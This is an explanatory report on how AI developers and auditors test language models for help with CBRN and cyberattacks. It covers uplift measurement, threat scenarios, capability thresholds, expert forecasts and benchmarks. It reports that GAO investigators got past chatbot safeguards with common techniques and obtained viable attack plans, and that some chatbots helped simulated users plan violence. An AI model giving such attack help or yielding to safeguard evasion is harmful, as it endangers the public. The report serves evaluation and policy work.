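# Evaluating whether language models can assist with national security and public health risks

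## What it means for a language model to help an attacker

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, most of this work concerns cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. AI companies, government institutes and independent researchers run the tests, ideally before a company releases a model. The companies then use the results to decide whether to release the model and what protections it needs.

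A language model helps an attacker if the attacker is more likely to succeed with it than without it. Nobody can measure this directly, because that would require staging real attacks and counting the successes. Testers use substitutes, and they often disagree about what a substitute shows. In November 2026, for example, an arm of the US Congress disagreed about this with the companies whose products it had tested.

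### The GAO test and the dispute over it

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. In spring 2026, at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, its investigators posed as ordinary users of four chatbots and tried to get help with either a bombing intended to kill many people or an attack on the power grid aimed at damaging the economy. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that they chose the platforms (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) using survey and web-traffic data and randomly assigned two to each scenario. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the consumer versions tested as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

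GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that all four chatbots tested produced usable attack information, each in under 12 hours. The investigators ran into safeguards every time, including refusals, deleted material and a suspended account, and always got past them with commonly known techniques. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. One expert, a bomb squad commander, confirmed that the device would detonate, GAO's Kevin Walsh said in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. GAO called the plans "largely viable", but they contained mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions an attack date that did not match any scheduled event, inaccurate maps and overlooked physical barriers. GAO withheld its prompts and did not disclose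 which chatbot produced which plan.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected to the test's design because GAO had set no baseline, meaning a measure of what the same people could have done without the model, usually with ordinary internet access. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) summarises the company's comments. Anthropic argued that without a baseline, GAO could not measure uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to succeed at a harmful task with a model than with other available means. It also rejected any comparison between the chatbots because they were tested on different scenarios.

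GAO conceded much of this. It agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance, that it had run them at a single point in time, and that nobody should use the results to rank the platforms. It said that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its work. Yet GAO claimed such an advantage in its own summary, where it wrote that the information "wasn't new" but that the chatbots assembled it within hours "rather than weeks or months".

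OpenAI also complained that GAO did not consistently separate what ChatGPT contributed from what the investigators supplied or looked up. MeriTalk confirms that the investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. An unknown part of each plan's quality is therefore due to the investigators' work.

GAO's finding still holds. GAO tested whether someone could turn a commercial chatbot to malicious use despite its safeguards. One success per product is enough to show that, and GAO succeeded with all four. Anthropic's objection applies to a stronger conclusion, that the chatbots make attacks more likely to succeed. Senator Hassan came close to that conclusion when she said the threat was "no longer theoretical", but the four trials cannot support it.

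### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Let p₀ be the probability that a given person succeeds at a harmful task with the baseline tools, and p₁ the probability that the same person succeeds with the model as well. There are two natural ways to express uplift:

difference = p₁ − p₀

ratio = p₁ ÷ p₀

The difference and the ratio between two success rates can give very different impressions of the same change. Suppose a model raises the chance of success from 2% to 4% for one group of would-be attackers and from 40% to 42% for another. Both increases are two percentage points, but the ratio is 2 for the first group and 1.05 for the second. A press release could truthfully report that the model doubles the risk from the first group, or that it raises the risk from the second by 5%.

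The difference in success rates is the more direct number for estimating harm. If 1,000 people in each group make an attempt, the model adds 20 successes in either group. The ratio measures how much the model changes one kind of attacker's chance of success, but it becomes misleading when the baseline is close to zero. A rise from 0.01% to 0.1% is tenfold but adds only nine successes in 10,000 attempts. If nobody in the baseline group succeeds, the ratio is undefined. Some studies also report the odds ratio, where the odds are p ÷ (1 − p) and p is the probability of success. The odds ratio is much larger than the ratio of probabilities when success is common. For example, going from 50% to 80% multiplies the probability by 1.6 and the odds by 4.

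Detecting small differences also requires large trials. The standard formula for comparing two proportions (80% power, 5% significance) gives a sample of about 1,100 people per arm to detect a rise from 2% to 4%, and about 9,500 per arm to detect a rise from 40% to 42%. GAO had one run on each of four products and no second arm, so it could not have detected either rise.

The probability of success also omits some of a model's effects. A model might change how many people attempt an attack, or let the same attacker do more damage, without changing p₁ for any given attempt. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recommends that evaluators record changes in speed, scale, reliability and concealment as well as in the expertise an attacker needs. GAO stressed speed. Whether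 planning takes a day or two months probably matters to an attacker, but how much it matters depends on the other obstacles the attacker faces.

### Novices, experts and the baseline

Attackers differ greatly in the other obstacles they face. The CSIS guide compares an attack to climbing a ladder whose rungs are expertise, money, materials, staff and equipment. Each attacker starts with some rungs in place, and a model may add more. Whether the attacker then reaches the top depends on which rungs were missing and whether information can replace them.

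A novice has few rungs and a very low p₀. An expert starts much higher, and may gain little from explanations of familiar material but a lot from help with one difficult step. In the invented figures above, novices go from 2% to 4% and experts from 40% to 42%. The size of each group then matters as much as the uplift. If ten thousand novices and fifty experts made an attempt, there would be 200 extra successes among the novices and one among the experts. These headcounts are also invented, and no evaluation supplies real ones.

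People with the skill to carry out a biological attack hardly ever want to. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that a model could give the skill to people who already have the motive. He also thinks models might let experts do damage on a larger scale. A tester needs different participants to check each of these forecasts.

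What an attacker lacks also depends on the weapon. No chatbot can supply enriched uranium or centrifuges, so the nuclear attackers who might gain most are states that already have scientists and industry. In biology and chemistry, a model can explain and troubleshoot, but someone still has to get the materials and do the laboratory work, much of which relies on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, also depend on getting the material. Cyberattacks have far fewer physical steps, so a model with the right tools can carry out much of one by itself, which makes it harder to distinguish helping an attacker from being the attacker.

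GAO's scenarios involved conventional explosives, firearms and a drone rather than CBRN weapons. But its investigators obtained help with choosing a place and a time for an attack, and this kind of operational planning is a part of the CBRN problem that testers have neglected. Most evaluations of biological risk cover the design and production of a pathogen. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates such risks, told Transformer that the operational side of an attack is less well understood. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin but had not worked out how to deliver it effectively when it attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack killed 14 people, and a better-planned one could have killed hundreds.

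The baseline must be defined as carefully as the attacker. Early sceptics argued that a chatbot could only repeat what a search engine would find. Götting replies that getting a synthesised answer to a question is starkly different from searching for the pieces and probably failing to find them. He may well be right, but this is a claim about the size of p₁ − p₀, which only a comparison can test. That comparison gets harder to set up every year because search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results. A tester who wants an internet-only group must either switch the summaries off, which makes the group less representative of real internet users, or leave them on, which gives the baseline group a language model too. Testers must also decide whether the "other available means" include older or freely downloadable models. If they do, the uplift from a new model shrinks, even though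 the total help available to an attacker does not.

### Dual use

Nearly every ability that testers worry about is dual use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. The software skills that let a model break into a network also let it find and repair weaknesses. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes attackers using AI to find new techniques and defenders using it to detect flaws in source code. In biology, advice on why an experiment failed is useful both to a vaccine researcher and to someone growing a pathogen.

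This limits how a developer can respond to a worrying test result. Making a model worse at biology would both protect and harm the public, so companies mostly leave the ability in place and try to control who benefits from it. Under OpenAI's published rules, its models should refuse when the context shows illicit intent, even if the same information would be fine in another context. But Walsh said that working out the reason behind a question is "currently beyond this technology".

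### What a model can do and what users can obtain

Evaluators need to measure both the model's underlying ability and what a user can extract from the product with its safeguards on. Safeguards are measures meant to stop users from getting harmful help, such as trained refusals, filters and account checks. To measure underlying ability, a developer can test a helpful-only model, a version made for testing that it has not trained to refuse. To measure what a user can extract, testers try to get harmful help from the finished product despite its safeguards.

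GAO tested chatbots with their safeguards in place, so its result depended on both the safeguards and the models' capabilities. If a chatbot had failed to produce a plan, an outside investigator could not easily have told whether the safeguards had blocked it or the model was incapable of producing one. The success is easier to interpret because it means the models could do what the investigators asked and the safeguards did not stop them.

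How badly the safeguards failed depends on how one counts failures. One company told GAO that its model had refused about a third of the agency's 300-odd prompts, redirected another third towards something less harmful, and given benign answers to the rest. OpenAI reviewed 325 responses and named three that it said fell short of its policies. Walsh was unimpressed, since the investigators had still got what they wanted. If an attacker can keep trying, the refusal rate matters less than whether some way around the refusals exists. OpenAI's three bad answers and GAO's viable plan may also be consistent, because a patient user can build a plan largely from answers that each look acceptable.

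Other testers do measure how often chatbots help. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes a test from late 2025 in which chatbots gave simulated users planning violence "actionable assistance" about 75% of the time. The figure reached 100% for Perplexity, whereas Claude discouraged violence in 76% of cases. These rates allow comparison between products, which GAO's design did not, but they still lack a baseline.

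All four companies said that their products had improved since the spring. OpenAI gave the prompts behind the three poor responses to its newer GPT-6 Astra, which refused them. This is only mildly reassuring, because OpenAI ran the check itself with prompts written to get past an older system, and a real attacker would adapt to the new one. Refusals also don't measure ability, and GPT-6 Astra may well be more capable than the model it replaced. Anthropic says it uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes that any single one can fail. On that assumption, a model's underlying ability is worth measuring even when it refuses harmful requests, because that ability determines how much is at stake if every layer fails.

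### Why testing comes before release

Regulators learn a lot about most products from accidents, but CBRN attacks are too rare for that. The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, are still the deadliest biological attack in modern US history. Suppose a certain kind of attack happens once every 25 years on average, and a new model doubles the rate. The expected number of attacks over the following decade would rise from 0.4 to 0.8, but there would still be a 45% chance of none. Detecting the change from records of real attacks would take a very long time, and people would die in those attacks.

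Cyberattacks are common enough to study as they happen, but there is no control group to show how an attack would have gone without AI. GAO cites a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in a widespread attack in February 2026. The attacker used stolen credentials to get into devices that had weak passwords and no second login step. The AI services may have made the attack possible or only made it quicker.

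The other reason is that some releases are permanent. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add filters or withdraw the model, which is how all four companies could claim improvements within months of GAO's test. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Its maker cannot add filters to or withdraw the copies people have already downloaded, whatever it later learns about the model's abilities.

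A model tested early still needs to be tested again, because users find new ways of working with it after release and better tools can raise its performance without any change to the model. CSIS recommends recurring evaluations for this reason.

### The kinds of test

Evaluators can choose from five main kinds of test. The cost ranking is rough because prices vary widely with the subject and the number of participants.

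| Kind of test | What testers do | Cost | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Put written questions to the model and score the answers | Low once the questions exist | Low: knowledge on paper, with no user and no action |
| Automated tasks | Give the model tools and a job to finish unaided, such as attacking a simulated network | Moderate, mostly for building the environment | Fairly high for cyberattacks, low where the real task has physical steps |
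| Trials with people | Compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet, on planning or writing tasks | High: recruitment, pay and expert graders | Higher, because users' own mistakes count, but the work stops at a document |
| Laboratory trials | Make the same comparison on harmless laboratory work | Highest: facilities, supervision and weeks of work | Closest to the physical task, though with safe stand-ins |
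| Safeguard tests | Try to get harmful help out of the finished product | Low to high, depending on the testers' skill and persistence | High for what users can obtain, but with no measure of uplift |

Cheap tests are most informative when a model does badly. A model that cannot answer textbook questions about a subject, even after a serious effort to get its best performance, is unlikely to guide a novice through the practical work. A good score is much less informative, because each more realistic test adds obstacles that the previous one left out. CSIS cites a biology study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, and a 153-person trial of actual laboratory work that found no significant effect. The two studies tested different people on different tasks, so they do not contradict each other, but the first result alone would probably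 have led readers to expect a larger effect in the second.

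## Choosing the attack scenarios and the level of ability that matters

Before choosing a kind of test, evaluators have to decide whom to test and what to ask them to do. They start with a threat scenario, which specifies the attacker, resources, goal and steps that the evaluation should represent, because a general worry that AI might help terrorists is too vague to settle those decisions.

### From a broad fear to a test

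Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, examines one scenario in detail for GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy. He first lists the possible attackers, who range from one to five people with no more than an undergraduate degree and a budget of $10,000 to $1 million, to a world-class team with at least $100 million, probably working for a state. He then combines these with different biological agents, ways of getting them and routes to harm, which include accidents and blackmail as well as attacks.

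From the many possible combinations, Righetti chooses a scenario in which up to five people, acting without orders from a state or terrorist organisation, engineer a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. This excludes Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than five people working on its weapons, and anthrax, which does not cause epidemics. He chooses epidemics because they could kill more people than most other biological attacks, and tiny groups because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves AI the most room to change the outcome. He accepts that this narrow scope probably makes his estimate a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

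The next step is to divide the path to harm into broad stages and ask where people get stuck. Righetti identifies three barriers: knowing which pathogen would cause an epidemic, obtaining materials and working for months without being noticed, and doing the laboratory work. He rates the first and third as hard and the second as medium, but rates the evidence for the two hard ones as limited. The experts he interviewed mostly denied that any single step blocks every attempt.

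A tester can't ask volunteers to make a pandemic virus, so each barrier needs a proxy task, a harmless task that requires the same skills. For laboratory work, the proxy could be a similar procedure with safe materials, or written questions about why an experiment failed. For planning, experts can grade a document that nobody will act on. Righetti would be worried if a randomised trial showed that AI enabled an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to synthesise influenza. He would also be worried if an expert panel judged AI-assisted attack plans "satisfactory". These thresholds are specific enough to test, although testers would have to replace influenza with something safe and then argue that the substitute was as difficult to make.

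### Multiplying the stages

A simple calculation shows why the choice of stage matters. Take an invented attack with four stages, which an attacker passes with probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5. The chance of passing all four is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

Now suppose a model helps at one or more stages.

| What the model changes | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5% |
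| First stage rises from 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.6% |
| Third stage rises from 0.1 to 0.2 | 1% |
| First stage becomes certain | 1% |
| Third stage becomes certain | 5% |
| Second and third stages both double | 2% |

Raising the success rate at the third stage by ten percentage points, from 10% to 20%, doubles the overall chance of success, while the same increase at the first stage, from 50% to 60%, raises it by only a fifth. Even perfect help with the first stage would at most double the overall chance, because half of all attackers could already pass it. A test that accurately measures large gains on an easy stage can therefore still provide little information about risk.

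The effects of help at several stages also multiply. Doubling the chance of success at the second or third stage alone adds half a percentage point to the overall chance, but doubling both adds one and a half. Evaluators who test each ability separately and find each gain tolerable could miss this combined effect.

Multiplying the four numbers is correct if each one is the success rate among people who have passed all the earlier stages. Testers rarely have such numbers. They usually recruit new volunteers for each task. Multiplying those results assumes independence, meaning that a person's chances at one stage don't depend on whether they passed the earlier ones.

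This assumption fails because people who are good at one kind of laboratory work tend to be good at others. In the extreme case, everyone who can pass the third stage can also pass the second. Then 10% of attackers get through both stages rather than 2%, and the overall chance is 2.5%, five times the original estimate. Help that doubles the share of attackers who pass the second stage no longer raises the overall chance, since the extra people all fail the third, while doubling the share who pass the third raises it to 5%.

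Other complications affect the stage probabilities themselves. An attacker who fails may try again, and three independent attempts at the third stage would give a 27% chance of at least one success. A model that helps people learn from failure might matter more over several attempts than in a single timed test. But a model could also give confident but wrong advice early on that ruins a later stage. Attackers may also avoid a stage, for example by stealing something instead of making it, which would make a test of their ability to make it irrelevant.

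Righetti converts success rates into a yearly risk using six quantities: how many people are in each group, how many of them could make the virus, how many the authorities would stop, how many would try, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people it would kill. In his main scenario, a model crosses both the laboratory and planning thresholds and nobody adds further protections. The share of STEM graduates who could make the virus rises from about 1% to 11%, and the share of PhDs in laboratory biology rises from about 20% to 40%. He also assumes that people without such a PhD become twice as likely to try. The yearly chance of an epidemic from this kind of attack rises from 0.15% to 1.0%.

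His 90% ranges run from 0.02% to 1.4% before and from 0.15% to 13% after. The same uncertain guesses about motives and epidemics enter both estimates, so the overlap doesn't mean that the model might make no difference. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the work and gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. No record of past attacks could confirm a figure this small, so the calculation is most useful for finding which guess people disagree about.

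### The developers' thresholds

AI companies set their own capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has said in advance that it will add protections or hold back a model. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI sets two levels, High and Critical, only for abilities that meet five conditions. The ability must be measurable and must have a plausible path to severe harm. The harm must be on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also have been out of reach with older tools, such as those of 2021, and be immediate or impossible to remedy. Biology, chemistry and cybersecurity qualify. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological weapons as a subject for further research, without a threshold.

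Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has separate thresholds for known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

| Threshold | Who gets help | To do what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biological and chemical | A "novice", meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | "create known biological or chemical threats" |
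| Anthropic CB-1 | People "with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate STEM degree | "create/obtain and deploy" weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| OpenAI Critical, biological and chemical | An expert, or nobody if the model can run the equipment itself | "develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or make a regulated or novel threat "without human intervention" |
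| Anthropic CB-2 | A "well-resourced team", for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Design and deploy a novel weapon that could match or exceed the harm of COVID-19, without recruiting a world-leading specialist |
| OpenAI High, cyber | No particular attacker | Automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automate finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities |
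| OpenAI Critical, cyber | No particular attacker | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or invent and carry out new attacks from "a high level desired goal" |

The two companies' biological thresholds are similar. Both start with known weapons and "novices" who have some technical education, then move to new weapons and experts. The cyber thresholds describe what the model can do rather than whom it helps. In September 2026, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had crossed the Critical cyber threshold.

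Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers deploying a weapon, while OpenAI's High threshold, as written, covers only creating one. A model that could have solved only Aum Shinrikyo's delivery problem would count towards Anthropic's threshold but perhaps not towards OpenAI's.

The companies also measure against old baselines. For its High level, OpenAI compares a novice using the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before modern chatbots. For CB-2, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Other companies' current models therefore don't count as "other available means", so a model can still meet a threshold when its rivals are equally dangerous. But testers can't easily give volunteers the internet of 2021, and a trial against today's internet will probably find a smaller difference than one against OpenAI's 2021 baseline.

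None of the novice thresholds includes a number. OpenAI's requires "meaningful" assistance and Anthropic's requires that the model "significantly" help. If a trial found that success rose from 5% to 8%, reasonable people could disagree about whether the model had crossed either threshold. Righetti's cutoff of ten percentage points would settle the question, though one could object that a nine-point increase is hardly safer than a ten-point one. Anthropic concedes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

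Developers can also change their thresholds. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) revised the CB-2 wording "to better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version was about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic presented the change as a clarification. But replacing a world-leading specialist sounds harder than assisting a team that already has experts, so the new wording may well set a higher bar. OpenAI's thresholds may change too. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework.

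### Asking experts how much an ability would matter

Where a threshold should lie depends on how much risk an ability adds. Nobody can observe this, so in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate it. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises their answers. Of the experts, 27 claimed expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and most had a doctorate. The participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then said how each of thirteen hypothetical AI abilities would change their estimate.

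The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. That estimate rose to 1.5% if a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of problems about experiments that have gone wrong. The generalists gave similar answers.

The experts also thought that protections could remove most of the increase. In a scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, the median risk is 1.25%. It falls to 0.4% if AI companies prevent users from getting around safeguards and the law requires companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. On these figures, the risk from the same AI ability depends heavily on the protections in place, so a capability test alone can't determine it.

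These medians are opinions, and the participants had no past events of this kind to practise on. Most of them also expected models to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found in April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 already did. That error doesn't prove that their risk estimates were wrong too, since predicting AI progress and predicting epidemics are different skills. But the 0.3% is hard to use as a baseline, because most of the people behind it assumed that models could not yet match the virologists.

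The experts' median estimate of the risk was also higher if a model scored high on a troubleshooting test (1.5%) than if half of non-experts actually made influenza (1.25%), even though the laboratory result would be much stronger evidence of danger. With 46 experts, the gap may just be noise. Alternatively, they may have read the test score as a sign that AI was advancing quickly in general. In that case, the increase from 0.3% to 1.5% is not the effect of that one ability, so it doesn't measure the risk a developer adds by releasing a model that passes the test.

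In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute later asked forecasters about the 153-person laboratory trial that had found no significant effect. After seeing the result, most of them slightly lowered their estimates of the likelihood of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They predicted that this likelihood would double if a future repeat of the trial found that a model made success five times as likely. The predicted increase in risk is much smaller than the increase in laboratory success, as one would expect if laboratory skill is only one of several barriers. The forecasts also moved closer together once people had seen the trial result and each other's answers, which could mean that they had learned something or only that they had copied each other.

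### Is information the bottleneck?

Some researchers doubt that the abilities in these surveys would change much. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the public evidence and concluded that existing models posed no immediate risk. Their main argument is that information matters mostly at an early stage, and that an attacker must still obtain materials and equipment, do difficult laboratory work and release the result. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access. They found no empirical study connecting better information from a model to success at the later stages.

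Peppin and colleagues also pointed out that the early experiments provided little evidence of danger. A study of students using chatbots had suggested a danger but had no comparison group using only the internet. RAND, a US research organisation, and OpenAI included such a group in trials with 45 and 100 participants respectively, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from using a model. Peppin and colleagues want evaluators to study the whole chain and to pay more attention to models built specifically for biology.

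The arithmetic supports their central point. In the invented chain, perfect information at an easy first stage would at most double the overall chance of success, and nearly all attackers would still fail. Their critics dispute the claim that a model supplies only information. Righetti treats it as a possible coach that adapts instructions, explains failures and teaches some of the tacit knowledge that novices need to succeed in the laboratory. Such a model would help at the third stage, where help would raise the overall chance most. Finding out whether any model does this well enough requires laboratory trials, because written plans like those in the RAND and OpenAI studies can't settle the question either way.

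Critics also argue that an attack involves more than laboratory work. Hailey Wingo of the Verification Research, Training and Information Centre told Transformer that help with planning a release could be a bigger near-term risk than help with designing a weapon. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience expects AI agents to start running specialised biological software for their users and explaining the output in plain language. If he is right, testers who follow the advice to concentrate on specialised tools will also need to test general chatbots, because untrained people will use those tools through chatbots.

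By August 2026, RAND (2026) had published a report expressing much more concern. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, said that AI was lowering "the technical, operational and motivational barriers" to biological attacks. The claim about motivation is the strongest of the three and the hardest to test. If attacks are rare because few people are willing to carry them out, a model could make many more people capable and the number of attacks might still barely change.

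Peppin and colleagues were right that the 2024 evidence did not show a danger, and right to ask for tests of the later stages of an attack. Their conclusion about the models is out of date, since o3 matched expert virologists on troubleshooting within months. But a troubleshooting test is written and involves no lab work, so the result weakens their conclusion without refuting their argument about the chain of steps an attack requires.

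### Novices or experts first?

The main argument for testing novices first is that they far outnumber experts. Righetti counts roughly 150,000 PhDs in laboratory biology and 20 million people with STEM bachelor's degrees. He assumes that, without AI, a PhD holder is ten times as likely as a graduate to try to make a virus in a given year. Even so, the graduates would supply about thirteen times as many would-be attackers. Novices are also convenient to study, because testers can recruit many people with similarly little experience and randomly assign them to groups.

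People who would rather start with experts argue that trials with novices give a late warning. Experts know what to ask and notice when an answer is wrong, so they should benefit from a new model well before beginners do. If a developer waits until novices succeed in a trial, skilled users may have had useful help for years. Past cases give this argument some support. Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programmes employed people with graduate degrees, and the main suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks was a senior US biodefence researcher.

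Experts are harder to test because they differ so much. Someone three years out of a doctorate and someone who has run a virology laboratory for twenty years are both experts, and a small trial could easily put more of the highly experienced people in one group. One remedy is a crossover design, in which each expert does one task with the model and a matched task without it, in random order, so that each person's results are compared with their own. But the tasks must be equally hard, and what an expert learns from the first may carry over to the second. A large enough randomised trial would also work, if testers could find and pay enough experts.

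The developers' lower thresholds concern people with basic training and known weapons, and the higher ones mostly concern experts and novel weapons. No threshold in the table is specifically about a partly trained person who wants to make a known weapon and is stuck on one or two steps. Such a person starts with a higher chance of success than a novice and may need much less help from a model. If experts do benefit first, risk would probably rise earliest among people like this, and a trial limited to complete beginners would miss that rise.

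A tester with money for only one trial might recruit people who have some laboratory experience but no training in the task being tested. Their results would not represent beginners or experts. But if the trial detected no benefit from the model, that would be more reassuring than the same result among beginners, who may fail for reasons that no chatbot can fix in a few weeks.

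## Question sets on biology and chemistry

Much of the testing relies on benchmarks because trials with volunteers take months, and a developer may release several models in that time. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare models. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the biological tests of eight AI developers for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Benchmarks made up about 40% of the tests at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind.

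### How experts build a benchmark

A researcher from SecureBio argues in the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that each test should measure one specific capability. Specialists in that skill write the questions, ideally about problems from their own work, and other specialists check them without knowing who wrote them. The team may also give the questions to non-experts with a search engine and drop any that the non-experts answer correctly, because a model that can answer only those adds little to what an attacker already has.

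A list of questions and correct answers about weapons would be useful to an attacker, so test makers can leave out the most dangerous subjects, ask about harmless organisms instead, or keep the real subjects without writing down the answers. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, object to harmless substitutes. Scientists publish less laboratory work on a dangerous, controlled bacterium than on a common one, but historians have written a lot about the dangerous one's use as a weapon. A model trained on these texts could answer questions about the real agent better or worse than questions about the substitute, and the test would not show which.

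Graders need only an answer key for multiple-choice questions. For written answers, they use a rubric that lists the points an answer must or must not contain. For numerical answers, test makers can accept any value within a set range. Scale AI's *SciPredict*, a harmless test in which models predict the results of real experiments, uses all three methods and has another model apply the rubrics. Using a model is faster than human grading, but the model can make mistakes.

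Experts take the same test so that testers can compare the models' scores with human scores. Few guidelines exist for building benchmarks, as NIST, the US standards agency, acknowledges. Two tests of "biology knowledge" can therefore measure quite different things.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the forecasters in the previous section used as a marker of danger, is probably the most informative of the widely used biology benchmarks. Each question describes a laboratory experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that its staff recruited 68 virologists, many of them at a scientific conference, with an average of almost six years of research experience. They contributed more than 500 questions from their own experiments. After double-blind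 review, editing and attempts by non-experts to find the answers online, 322 questions remained, 221 of them with an image. SecureBio left out general laboratory methods and a small amount of material it considered too hazardous.

For the human comparison, SecureBio gave each expert only questions from the areas where they claimed to be strongest. Ho and Berg note that the experts averaged only 22.1%, even though they could use the internet.

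| Who took the test | Score | Share of experts beaten |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, on their own specialities | 22.1% | n/a |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 (tested before release, April 2026) | 52.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (limited release, June 2026) | about 54% | 100% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro was the first model to beat the median expert. It was released in February 2024, over a year before SecureBio published the test. The GPT-5.5 result comes from a later assessment by SecureBio, which found that only Gemini 3.1 Pro had previously beaten every expert. The GPT-5.6 figure comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives a higher range of 55% to 61% for the latest models, perhaps because it covers different models or settings.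 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found "mixed changes" across SecureBio's biology tests and no distinct step up.

SecureBio has a plausible explanation for the models' lead over the experts. The correct answer to a VCT question is the view that a few virologists agreed on, and individual virologists were worse at identifying that view than SecureBio had expected. Models have learned from papers, forums and patents by many specialists, so using one may be like asking many colleagues. If so, the test measures an ability relevant to the scenarios in the previous section, since a small group working in secret has few colleagues to ask. But the test covers standard methods that virologists use every day for legitimate work, and SecureBio says that the score does not measure how hazardous a model is.

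### What other question sets measure

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is older and much easier to run. It has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Ho and Berg say many of them resemble a science quiz, possibly because the test was designed to support research on making models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that OpenAI's o1 scored about 87% on WMDP, compared with 60% for human experts.

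ProtocolQA, part of FutureHouse's LAB-Bench collection of biology research tasks, is closer to laboratory work. Models must find errors that were deliberately added to published laboratory procedures. Ho and Berg doubt that these errors resemble the ones people make. They also point out that an attacker could read the correct published version.

Ackerman and colleagues designed the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark to cover more of the attacker's path, including steps that are not strictly biological. Its 1,010 open-ended requests name real pathogens but come without reference answers. In a pilot with one freely downloadable model, 15 experts in biology, biodefence or covert operations rated the replies for accuracy, completeness, novelty and danger. They also estimated how likely a typical user was to accept each reply instead of trying again or looking elsewhere. An answer key can't measure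 this likelihood, which matters a great deal when the reply is wrong.

Expert rating is labour-intensive. After the team removed refusals and nonsense, such as answers that confused the bacterium brucella with Brussels sprouts, the experts had 942 replies to rate. Each expert rated between 200 and 400 of them, which works out at roughly three to six ratings per reply. Repeating this for every new model would be expensive, and a change of experts could shift the scores even if the model stayed the same.

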